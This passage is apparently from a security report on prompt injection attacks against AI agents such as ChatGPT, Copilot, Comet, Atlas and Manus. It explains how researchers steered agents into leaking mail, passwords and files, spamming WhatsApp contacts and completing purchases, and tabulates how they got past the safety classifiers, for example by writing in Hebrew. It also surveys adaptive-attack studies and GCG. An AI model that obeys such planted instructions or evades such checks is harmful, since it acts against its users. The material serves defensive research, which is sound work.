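Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how its researchers got round the rule against ChatGPT changing web addresses. The email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them one after another, without changing any. To keep the characters in order, the researchers prepared a separate set of addresses for each position, so a ten-character secret needs 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits. Designing this took some understanding of how information can leak through a choice among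 permitted actions, which is a familiar idea in security. It also took evidence that the model would carry out such a laborious procedure. Radware reports that an improved version worked every time, but doesn't say how many times it tried.

The researchers also made the attack persist by using ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about the user between conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two rules. A chat that had used Connectors could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's link stored in memory. But the first rule did not stop ChatGPT from using memory first and then reading the mailbox. So the researchers prepared a file that, once the user shared it with ChatGPT, stored an instruction in memory to read a certain email before every reply. The second rule did not block the links because they were in the email rather than in memory. Finding the gap meant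 testing the application's rules in a different order, as a tester would with an online shop's checkout. In another variant, the email had ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent them the same email.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only if they appear in a well-known public index or the user has supplied them. The fix limits where the data can go but does not stop the model from following instructions in the email.

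A flaw in the AI agent Manus put the user's mail at risk in another way, by letting an email run code. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs connected Manus to a Gmail account and emailed that account a hidden instruction. Manus flagged the instruction as malicious and warned the user. The researchers concluded from the warning's wording that the agent had started to follow the instruction before a security check interrupted it. They then looked for a way to disguise the instruction so that the check would miss it.

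They tried several, including Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain letters and digits. The one that worked was JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript programs with only a handful of different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to show its contents, and in doing so ran it as a program on the server. It warned the user only after the code had run.

The test program was a harmless statement, and TechRadar reports no theft of data. Still, an attacker who can run code in an agent's working environment doesn't need the model to carry out each later step, unlike in the EchoLeak and ZombieAgent attacks. The researchers tried one disguise after another and found that JSFuck, a curiosity that web programmers know, would pass the check. They reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme for security researchers and say the attack no longer works.

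## How links and browsing agents are exploited

The attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Manus all began with a message in the victim's inbox. Attackers can also put their instructions in a link, or on a web page that an agent reads while it has access to the victim's accounts.

### SearchLeak: a prompt inside a link

*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes how one click could leak an employee's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The three-stage attack targeted Copilot's Enterprise Search, which answers questions using a company's mail, calendars and files.

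The first exploited the way search sites usually put the query in the page's address. On an ordinary search engine, opening a link with a query in it just brings up results. Copilot, however, passed the query to its model as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could write a link that told Copilot to search the victim's mail and put a message's subject line in the address of an image. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so filters that check a link's domain were unlikely to block it.

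Copilot's answer then contained the HTML code for an image. To guard against dangerous HTML, Microsoft had Copilot wrap each answer in a tag that makes the browser show code as plain text. But Copilot added the tag only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it streamed, so it requested the image before the tag arrived. This is a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

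The remaining defense was the content security policy, which allowed the browser to contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying its address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture from there. The attacker's HTML requested a Bing page and supplied an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen subject line written into the address. When Bing's servers requested that address, they sent the subject line to the attacker. The policy didn't block this request because a content security policy restricts only the browser.

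Email subject lines often contain one-time login codes, which can stay valid for several minutes, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Copilot could search anything the employee could open, so Varonis also lists meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans as at risk, though its example extracts only a subject line.

### What happens if one stage is missing

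Removing any one stage would have stopped the attack. If Copilot had shown the query and waited for the user to press Enter, the attacker could not have put HTML into the answer just by getting someone to click. If the application had cleaned the answer before displaying any of it, the browser would have shown the code as text and made no request. If Bing had not been on the list, or had not fetched outside pages, the stolen text would never have reached the attacker.

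Repairing one stage does not guarantee lasting protection, because an attacker may find a substitute. EchoLeak, for example, brought its instructions in by email and sent the data out through Teams. About a year after Microsoft repaired that flaw, Varonis disclosed another permitted Microsoft service that would fetch an attacker's page. Varonis advises companies to check their lists of permitted domains for every one that does this.

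SearchLeak also required less knowledge of models than EchoLeak. The EchoLeak email had to look like a message to a person, but the SearchLeak prompt was a short, undisguised list of instructions. Copilot passed the prompt to its model as the user's own request, so even a model that perfectly distinguished the user's words from everyone else's would have followed it. BodySnatcher worked for a similar reason.

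An attacker still had to know that Copilot would carry out several steps and write an image tag. Varonis had learned this from Reprompt, its earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. Varonis's researchers were surprised that the same kind of link worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have more safeguards.

### Three severity ratings

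Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, which can give different results from CVSS, an industry standard. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists a CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium.

Some reports instead give a score of 7.5 and attribute it to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The Next Web rejects that figure and writes that the NVD shows the same 6.5 as Microsoft. A copy of the NVD's change log, in cvefeed.io's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), shows why the figures differ. The database received Microsoft's assessment on 4 June and added its own on 8 June. The only difference is that Microsoft recorded that the victim has to do something, while the NVD recorded that the victim does not. The attack needs a click, so 6.5 is the better score.

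The scores are also a poor guide to how SearchLeak compares with EchoLeak. Both attacks took data from the same assistant and sent it out through another Microsoft service. NIST scored both 7.5, but Microsoft scored EchoLeak nearly three points higher than SearchLeak. Only one of those points is due to the click that SearchLeak requires.

Microsoft has fully mitigated SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install, and it knows of no exploitation.

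### Why the same-origin policy does not contain a browsing agent

Copilot's search could only look things up, but a browsing agent can also open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It does this in a browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. Examples include Perplexity's Comet browser and Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025.

Suppose a user has a bank's website open in one tab and a hostile page in another. The browser's same-origin policy stops scripts on the hostile page from reading the bank's page. The hostile page can still make the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser may attach the user's login cookie. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, or CSRF. Websites defend against it by putting a random token in each form and rejecting any request without it. The hostile page can't supply the token because the same-origin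 policy stops it from reading the form.

Suppose the user asks an agent to deal with the hostile page, and the agent follows an instruction there to make a bank transfer. The agent opens the bank's real form and fills it in, and the browser submits it with the right cookie and token. To the bank, this looks like an ordinary request from its customer. The browser enforces the same-origin policy throughout, but that policy restricts scripts, and the attacker's instruction passed between the sites through the agent's prompt.

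Soon after Atlas appeared, University of Sydney (2025) described how a shopping site could trick the agent into submitting a transfer form in an open banking tab. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* argues that browsing agents bring back cross-site request forgery (CSRF). The agent attack is worse than classic CSRF in one respect, because the agent can read the bank's page and take what it finds there to the attacker's site. In classic CSRF, the attacker can send a request but can't see the reply.

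The same-origin policy has never protected users from deception. Someone can read a fraudulent message in one tab and send money in another without breaking any browser rule. Browsing agents have the same weakness, and they read whatever strangers have posted.

### A calendar invitation that opened local files

Futurism's *Agent Grift* recounts how researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, showed in August 2025 that hidden text in a public Reddit post could steer Comet. In March 2026 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed more serious attacks on Comet under the name PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades someone to paste a harmful command into their computer. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes PleaseFix as the same technique applied to agents.

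Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the first attack. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation to a job interview, with believable details at the top and instructions for the agent below a long stretch of blank lines. When the victim asks Comet to accept the meeting, Comet reads the whole description and goes to the attacker's website for further instructions, which present a search of the victim's files as a game. Comet finds a file of passwords, reads it, and opens a web address that includes the file's contents. All this can happen in the background while the victim sees only the calendar.

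Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The attacker makes opening files look like a step in accepting the meeting, rather than openly telling the agent to steal a file. The agent then combines the user's request and the attacker's aim in one plan.

The researchers exploited Comet without needing the model's weights or gradients. They extracted its standing instructions and copied the format it uses for reminders to itself and the way it labels the buttons on a page. This is knowledge of the application layer, but it is useful only because a model gives more weight to text in a familiar format. The rest was trial and error. The researchers set up one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, then rewrote the invitation until it worked with many different requests. They found, for example, that instructions in Hebrew got past the safeguards more easily.

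### Barring the agent from local files

Zenity reported the flaw in October 2025. Perplexity classed it as critical and changed the browser's code to stop the agent from opening "file://" addresses, which lead to files on the user's computer. The user can still open them. Text on a web page can't override this block, because the browser's code enforces it regardless of the model's output.

The code still has to recognise every way of writing a forbidden address. Perplexity issued the fix on 23 January 2026, and within four days Zenity had bypassed it by adding a prefix that browsers use to show a page's source code. Perplexity fixed that too, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the fix worked. Zenity's later overview, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, lists a second bypass, which added a file ending. Zenity reported it to Perplexity but gives no date for a fix. Both bypasses resemble the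 gap in Copilot's link filter that EchoLeak used. An experienced web tester would look for such gaps without knowing anything about language models.

Blocking access to local files also leaves the user's online accounts exposed. In a second post, *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs used another calendar invitation to reach 1Password, a password manager that works with Comet. Once the user had unlocked 1Password's browser extension, it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically logged the browser in to the password vault. Comet could then open the vault, reveal a password and send it to the attacker. It could also change the account's main password and collect the secret key needed to log in from a new device, which gave the attacker access to the whole vault.

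1Password's encryption and login checks worked as designed, but they protect against outsiders, and Comet was acting as the user. Two-factor authentication would have prevented the account takeover but not the theft of individual passwords. 1Password then added settings that turn off automatic login and require the user's approval before the extension fills in a password. Zenity says the two settings together would have stopped the attack, but users have to turn them on. Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let companies block the agent from chosen sites.

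### Atlas and the WhatsApp messages

Zenity targeted Atlas next because it considered Atlas the best defended of the browsing agents. For example, Atlas could not open local files and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. Zenity presented its results at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026.

The researchers planted a comment under a popular post on X. If a user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter mentioned in the post, the comment would send Atlas to the attackers' website instead. That site presented a series of tasks as part of the sign-up, including sending messages from the user's real WhatsApp account, which the site described as a mock version.

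Four safeguards stood in the way, and the researchers had to discover how each one behaved.

| Safeguard | What the researchers discovered | How they got past it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for malicious pages | It judged one screenful at a time | They spread the instructions down a long page |
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection | It reacted strongly to English and weakly to Hebrew | They wrote in Hebrew |
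| A check on visits to sensitive sites | It judged whether the user wanted the action, and ran only when Atlas navigated to the site | They tied the action more closely to the user's request |
| A standing instruction to ask before sending a message | The model could be persuaded that it already had an answer | They supplied the user's consent in advance |

The researchers found the first weakness by accident, when they moved between a laptop and a desktop and noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on the smaller screen. The check on sensitive sites turned out to be another judgement by a model, which they realised when they tried other ways of reaching WhatsApp. They had first taken it for a fixed ban on the site because Atlas just stopped.

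Atlas sent a phishing message to every contact in the victim's WhatsApp account. The researchers exploited no vulnerability in WhatsApp and did not break its encryption, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts*. Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", but as with EchoLeak, the victim must first make a request, in this case about the right thread. Zenity published videos but no success rate.

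### The purchase that Amazon's assistant completed

For the second experiment, the researchers used the same methods to send Atlas to Amazon. The agent put a tablet in the victim's basket and changed the delivery address to the attackers', but stopped at the final purchase button every time. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get past this, but no wording they tried had any effect. They concluded that a limit in Atlas's code, rather than another classifier, prevented the agent from clicking the button. However, they inferred this from the agent's behavior, and they had earlier briefly mistaken the WhatsApp check for a fixed ban.

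Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can order whatever is in the customer's basket. The researchers got Atlas to open a chat with Rufus and ask it to complete the purchase of the tablet, which it did. They didn't need to inject anything into Rufus, because it received a normal request from a logged-in customer's account.

OpenAI's limit was meant to prevent unauthorised purchases, but it covered only one button. Any other way of making the same purchase could get around it, including one built by another company. Amazon could not tell from the request itself that an agent was typing.

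### What OpenAI did

Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February and said it was actively working on resistance to such injections. Sources disagree on whether the flaws have been fixed. Zenity writes that there is no patch and can't be a simple one, because agents are meant to read content and act on it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes the findings as unpatched. But OpenAI told Wired, in a statement that The Indian Express quotes, that it had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue and strengthen protections in Atlas".

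Both accounts could be true if the update stops the exact attacks Zenity performed but not every variation of them. Zenity does not report retesting the attacks after the update, so its write-up does not show whether they still worked in August. OpenAI was already planning to retire Atlas on 9 August, four days after the presentation, and said the protections would carry over to the browsing features of its new ChatGPT app. That app is not one of the five products in which Zenity demonstrated attacks.

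In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers would probably persist (Nolan, 2025). Its main defence at the time was an automated attacker, which Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* describes. OpenAI trained a model to write malicious instructions, try them on Atlas in a simulation and learn from the results. It then trained Atlas to resist the attacks that had worked. One of those attacks had led Atlas to send a resignation letter when the user wanted an out-of-office reply.

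OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible, read its confirmation requests carefully, and give it narrow instructions. Staying logged out would have prevented the WhatsApp attack, because Atlas would have had no account to send from. Zenity objects that many of the most useful tasks require a login, and that people who see many confirmation requests start approving them without reading. Narrow instructions probably would not have helped much in these experiments, because signing up for a newsletter and accepting a meeting are already quite narrow tasks.

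### The old parts and the new one

Most of the individual flaws have counterparts from before language models.

| Part of the attack | Older counterpart | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| A link makes Copilot search the victim's mail | Links that trigger an action on a site where the victim has logged in | The link can describe a task in plain English |
| The image loads before the answer is cleaned | Race conditions in sanitisers | Streamed answers leave a gap before the cleaning |
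| Bing fetches the attacker's address | Server-side request forgery | Nothing |
| An agent reads one site and acts on another | Cross-site request forgery | The agent uses the site's real forms and can bring data back |
| A rewritten address gets past the block on files | Incomplete address filters | Nothing |
| Rufus completes the order for Atlas | A program misusing its authority on someone else's behalf | An ordinary request in a chat is enough |

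Programs for developers often accept any request from the same computer, assuming that only the owner can make one. Zenity's overview also describes getting Comet to open such a program, which gave Zenity control of the victim's machine. The attack resembles SSRF, a familiar technique, except that the agent makes the request from the user's computer instead of a company's server.

Text written by a stranger can now direct software that acts with the user's authority. In SearchLeak, according to Varonis, an outsider could exploit the race condition and the Bing address only because a link could give Copilot instructions. In the Comet and Atlas attacks, nearly all the difficulty was in getting the agent to follow the text. After that, the researchers needed only normal browser functions.

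Some attacks on browsing agents work without persuading the model to do anything. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, has had flaws that allowed attacks with and without persuasion. Zenity hid instructions in an email, and when the user asked for a summary of the inbox, Claude loaded code that copied the user's mail and shared the user's Google Drive files with the attacker. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports as "informative", and SecurityWeek describes the flaw as unpatched in August 2026. An attack from the security firm Manifold needed no hidden instructions. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the Claude extension started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's mail. The flaw was apparently still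 open when Constantin wrote in July. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products.

Fraudsters have always sent people misleading messages, but they can't practise on an exact copy of the victim the way Zenity did with Comet. Zenity points out that this practice gives the vendor a chance to catch the attacker, because every failed version passes through the vendor's product first.

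## Steering the model without seeing inside it

Zenity's researchers got Comet to open a victim's files by rewriting a calendar invitation until the attack worked. Web testers use trial and error too, as CodeWall's agent did with Lilli's database. But a database follows fixed rules, so an input that works once normally works again, while language models are less consistent. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed successful attacks against the same model, and about a third failed. Classical application security does not cover how to find wording that works on such a system.

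### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe the search for working text as a loop in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and updates them. Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to summarise the inbox in rhyme. In the first newsletter, the attacker asks for rhyme, and the assistant ignores the request. In the second, the attacker explains that the publisher's house style requires rhyme, and the assistant mentions the house style but still writes prose. Both attempts fail, but the second comes closer, so the attacker keeps it and revises it.

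A person can run this loop by hand, or a search program can run it by having a language model write variations on the best attempts so far. With reinforcement learning, the attacker also trains that model to write better attempts. Only the fourth method, gradient-based attacks, needs white-box access.

Without some measure of progress, the loop is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues' search program therefore used a separate model to read the target's response and rate each attempt from 1 to 10. A human attacker makes the same judgement by reading the responses.

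### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) used these methods against twelve published defences. The designers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose algorithms not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to each defence.

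| Type of defence | Idea | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark which text to trust, repeat the user's request, or add a specially optimised prompt | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Have a separate classifier look for attacks | 90% to 94% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
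| Secret checks: Data Sentinel, MELON | Test the model in a way the attacker doesn't know about | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on tasks like those its designers had used, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. The underlying model also made a large difference. The filter results come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers put OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini behind the same filters, the search program succeeded in 49% to 81% of cases. They expect a larger budget would have raised those rates, but they did not show it.

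Only RPO faced a gradient-based attack, which succeeded in 96% of cases, slightly less often than reinforcement learning did. Nasr and colleagues call gradient methods for language models still unreliable and generally recommend working directly with text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues give some reasons in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word, so gradients are a poorer guide for text. Many successful attacks also rely on personas, long conversations or social engineering, whereas the optimisers tend to produce gibberish.

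Some of the attacks that used no gradients from the target still relied on more than its text output. Against RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the attacking model's score depended on the probability the target assigned to the wanted words. Against the filters, the search program used the filter's confidence score. Someone writing to a stranger's email assistant would see neither those probabilities nor a confidence score. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

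### People against a search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The organisers did not tell them whether the agent had a defence, or which one.

The contest and the search program shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. People also needed fewer queries.

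However, the contest compared hundreds of people with a single run of the search program on each scenario. The program's results varied widely between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search program beat the other two. The contest therefore shows that a large group of people will find a successful attack, but it provides much less evidence about whether a typical person would. Most individual attempts failed. Against MELON, for example, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the contest's six models.

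Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections against a varied group of defending models. On scenarios from a public contest held in late 2025, GPT-Red found working attacks in far more cases than the human participants did. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt. GPT-Red had no access to the target's weights, but it sometimes had the full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities of its words as well, so it too had more information than an outsider would.

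### What the attacker gained by knowing the defence

MELON gives the clearest measurement of how much it helps an attacker to know an application's design. It runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise whatever the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call cannot have come from the user's request, so MELON flags the data as containing planted instructions.

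With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the search program succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON's design. It happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action in the first run but not in the second. When the researchers gave the program the full published design, it soon began writing conditional instructions, which asked for the action but told the model to ignore the request if its task was to write a summary. The success rate rose to 95%.

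The additional knowledge concerned ordinary program logic around the model, and the attacker could get it by reading a paper. Malware authors use a similar trick when they write programs that behave well inside a virus scanner's test environment. But a security tester who spotted the weakness would still have to write a condition that the model would obey, and the attack program found its condition by experiment. The program also achieved most of its success before it had any information about the design.

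In their reinforcement learning attacks, Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing each defence. This is normal practice in security research, which assumes that attackers will eventually learn how a defence works.

### Success rates in public contests

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is a public contest that the security company Gray Swan runs with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

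Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation that the agent would insert their text into, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn with the agent.

However, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection if attempts are easy to repeat. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after eight attempts at a rate of 8.5%, and after 139 attempts at 0.5%.

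Some tasks were evidently much harder to subvert than others, so persistence would work on some and perhaps never on others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. If they had spread these evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the model would have withstood every attempt in about seven scenarios. It did so in 24, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

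Attacks that worked on more resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones. Dziemian and colleagues tried the successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one product and use them on another, provided the first is at least as hard to attack.

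### Newer models

The models in that contest are about a year old. Gray Swan has held more rounds since, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the arena. They tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved.

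Their attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in pairs. The agents shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, and had up to 320 attempts between them at each of 100 scenarios. The goal in each scenario was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model might resist an obvious theft only because it recognises the theft, and still follow an attacker's other instructions. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the models resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

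| Target model | After 150 attempts | After the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and inspect their internals. But the attacking agents worked only from what the models did in response.

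The attacking model's strength mattered a great deal. Three weaker Gemini models made no progress against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts. Compared with weaker attackers, Argon was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task and at rewording requests to arouse less suspicion, and it abandoned unpromising approaches sooner.

The researchers had switched off Google's external defences, so these numbers describe models without the protection of a finished product. In a smaller test with the defences on, they used GLM-5.3 as the attacker, with at most 25 attempts, and succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. That rate is much lower, but the test also had different goals, a weaker attacker and a smaller budget, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the defences.

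Fixed tests of agents also give a wide range of results. *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across several families of models, and that the models almost never openly refused. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found full success in 5.6% of 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software, and open refusal in 68.4%. These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks, attacks and scoring all differed. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's attack success rate of 3.2% looked very good only because many of its runs reached a spending limit and stopped early.

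### One attempt or many

A test that allows the attacker only one attempt can make a model look almost perfectly safe. Jain and colleagues had three models attack one another across 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per contest. The defending model started afresh each round, while the attacker could see all its earlier attempts. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests, and the rates were still rising.

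Extra attempts seem to help mostly because the attacker learns about the target, not just because it gets more chances. Jain and colleagues tested this in three scenarios by removing the attacker's memory of its earlier attempts while still allowing it 15. It succeeded in 0 of 36 contests, compared with 13 of 36 when it could remember. The samples are small, but Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern in a different test. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that started from scratch each time.

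What the attacker learns about one model may not apply to others. In one scenario, the attacker tried to extract a password that the model had been told to protect. In a larger follow-up, it succeeded in 30 of 60 contests against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 3 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another scenario, it tried to pass off a forged reviewer score as genuine, which worked in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and never against Claude.

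In Microsoft's email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted how many times the teams that beat each defence had failed against it first.

| Defence | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| A classifier that reads the text of the email | 89 |
| TaskTracker, which monitors the model's activations | 159 |
| A second language model that judges the email | 506 |

The averages hide large differences between teams and exclude teams that never succeeded. TaskTracker is the most interesting case for whether attackers need a model's internals, because this defence uses them to detect attacks. Participants could beat it by trial and error through the contest website, although the organisers also pointed them to public material on how the defences worked.

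An attacker had to make the model call the mail tool without a defence catching the email, but wording forceful enough to sway the model was also more likely to look like an attack. About 19% of the emails that a defence caught had made the model call the mail tool, compared with only 4% of those that no defence caught.

In the contest's second phase, nobody got past all the defences at once when the model was GPT-4o-mini, but Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even against several filters combined. Feedback may explain the difference, because the search program received the model's answers and the filters' scores, while Microsoft's participants saw neither. The second phase was also shorter and drew fewer people, so the result does not prove that the combination is unbreakable.

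Some attacks from the contest still work on models that the participants never attacked. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them without the filters, the attacks succeeded in 47% of cases on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5, which had failed at most 0.2% of the time on standard tests of agents.

### Is this a separate skill?

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that security testers need to extend their methods. A penetration tester normally proves a flaw by gaining something concrete, such as a password, a file or control of a server. In a system run partly by a model, the attacker's leverage is "behavioral rather than primarily structural", so an attacker can make the system do the opposite of its job without compromising any server.

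In one hypothetical example, an assistant sorts security alerts for a company. An outsider has no account and no access to the model's weights or standing instructions. But the outsider can choose the text of a web address or file name that the company's monitoring software will record and the assistant will read. If that text leads the assistant to mark a serious break-in as harmless, the attack on the assistant has succeeded without an account or any access to the model's internals.

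Testing for this requires some unfamiliar habits. The tester has to define beforehand what would count as failure, repeat each attack many times because one strange answer proves little, and report how often the attack worked and under what conditions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider conventional testing necessary but no longer sufficient. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how conventionally trained testers perform.

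A sceptic could reply that this "skill" is just practice with a chat window, since anyone can open an account and experiment without a degree in machine learning. The contests partly support this view. The most successful techniques in the Gray Swan arena included text that imitates the model's own reasoning, instructions to stop thinking about safety, and promises of reward or threats of punishment. Two of these are old forms of social engineering. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and a person who obtained it could use it without understanding why it worked.

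People can learn to attack models through practice, without formal training, but some become much better at it than others. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants probably had a disproportionate effect on their results. They identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across models and scenarios, and in four of these groups a single person had supplied every attack. In the hardest version of Microsoft's data-theft task on GPT-4o-mini, with all the defences running, about one team in six succeeded.

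Attackers can also write this skill down. In one experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, attacking agents started without notes and added a plain-language description of each new method that worked. The notes contained nothing about the target's weights. With them, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the agents could not keep notes from one scenario to the next.

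Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at writing prompt injections are also better at other kinds of hacking. Gemini 4 Argon was by far their best attacker, and it also scored highest on a test of exploiting flaws in ordinary software. But the pattern depends heavily on that one model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the software test and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet GLM-5.3 was no better at prompt injection.

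## When access to internals does matter

Google DeepMind's attacking agents never examined the internals of their targets, even the open-weight ones. Attackers who do examine internals can use an open model to calculate an attack on a closed one. They can also pursue goals they can't achieve by sending messages to a chatbot, such as permanently removing a model's safety training. These two abilities make the best case against the claim that attackers don't need a model's internals.

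### How GCG calculates an attack

The best-known gradient-based attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It adds a suffix of 20 filler tokens to a request the model would normally refuse, then changes the suffix one token at a time until the model complies. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

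GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request and repeating it, because a model that has begun this way will probably continue. GCG doesn't target a particular harmful answer, since many different answers would do. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be less reliable, because a suffix that changed the request to something harmless, such as telling a joke, could also produce that word.

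A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole opening is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and GCG minimises the negative logarithm of that product, known as the loss:

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

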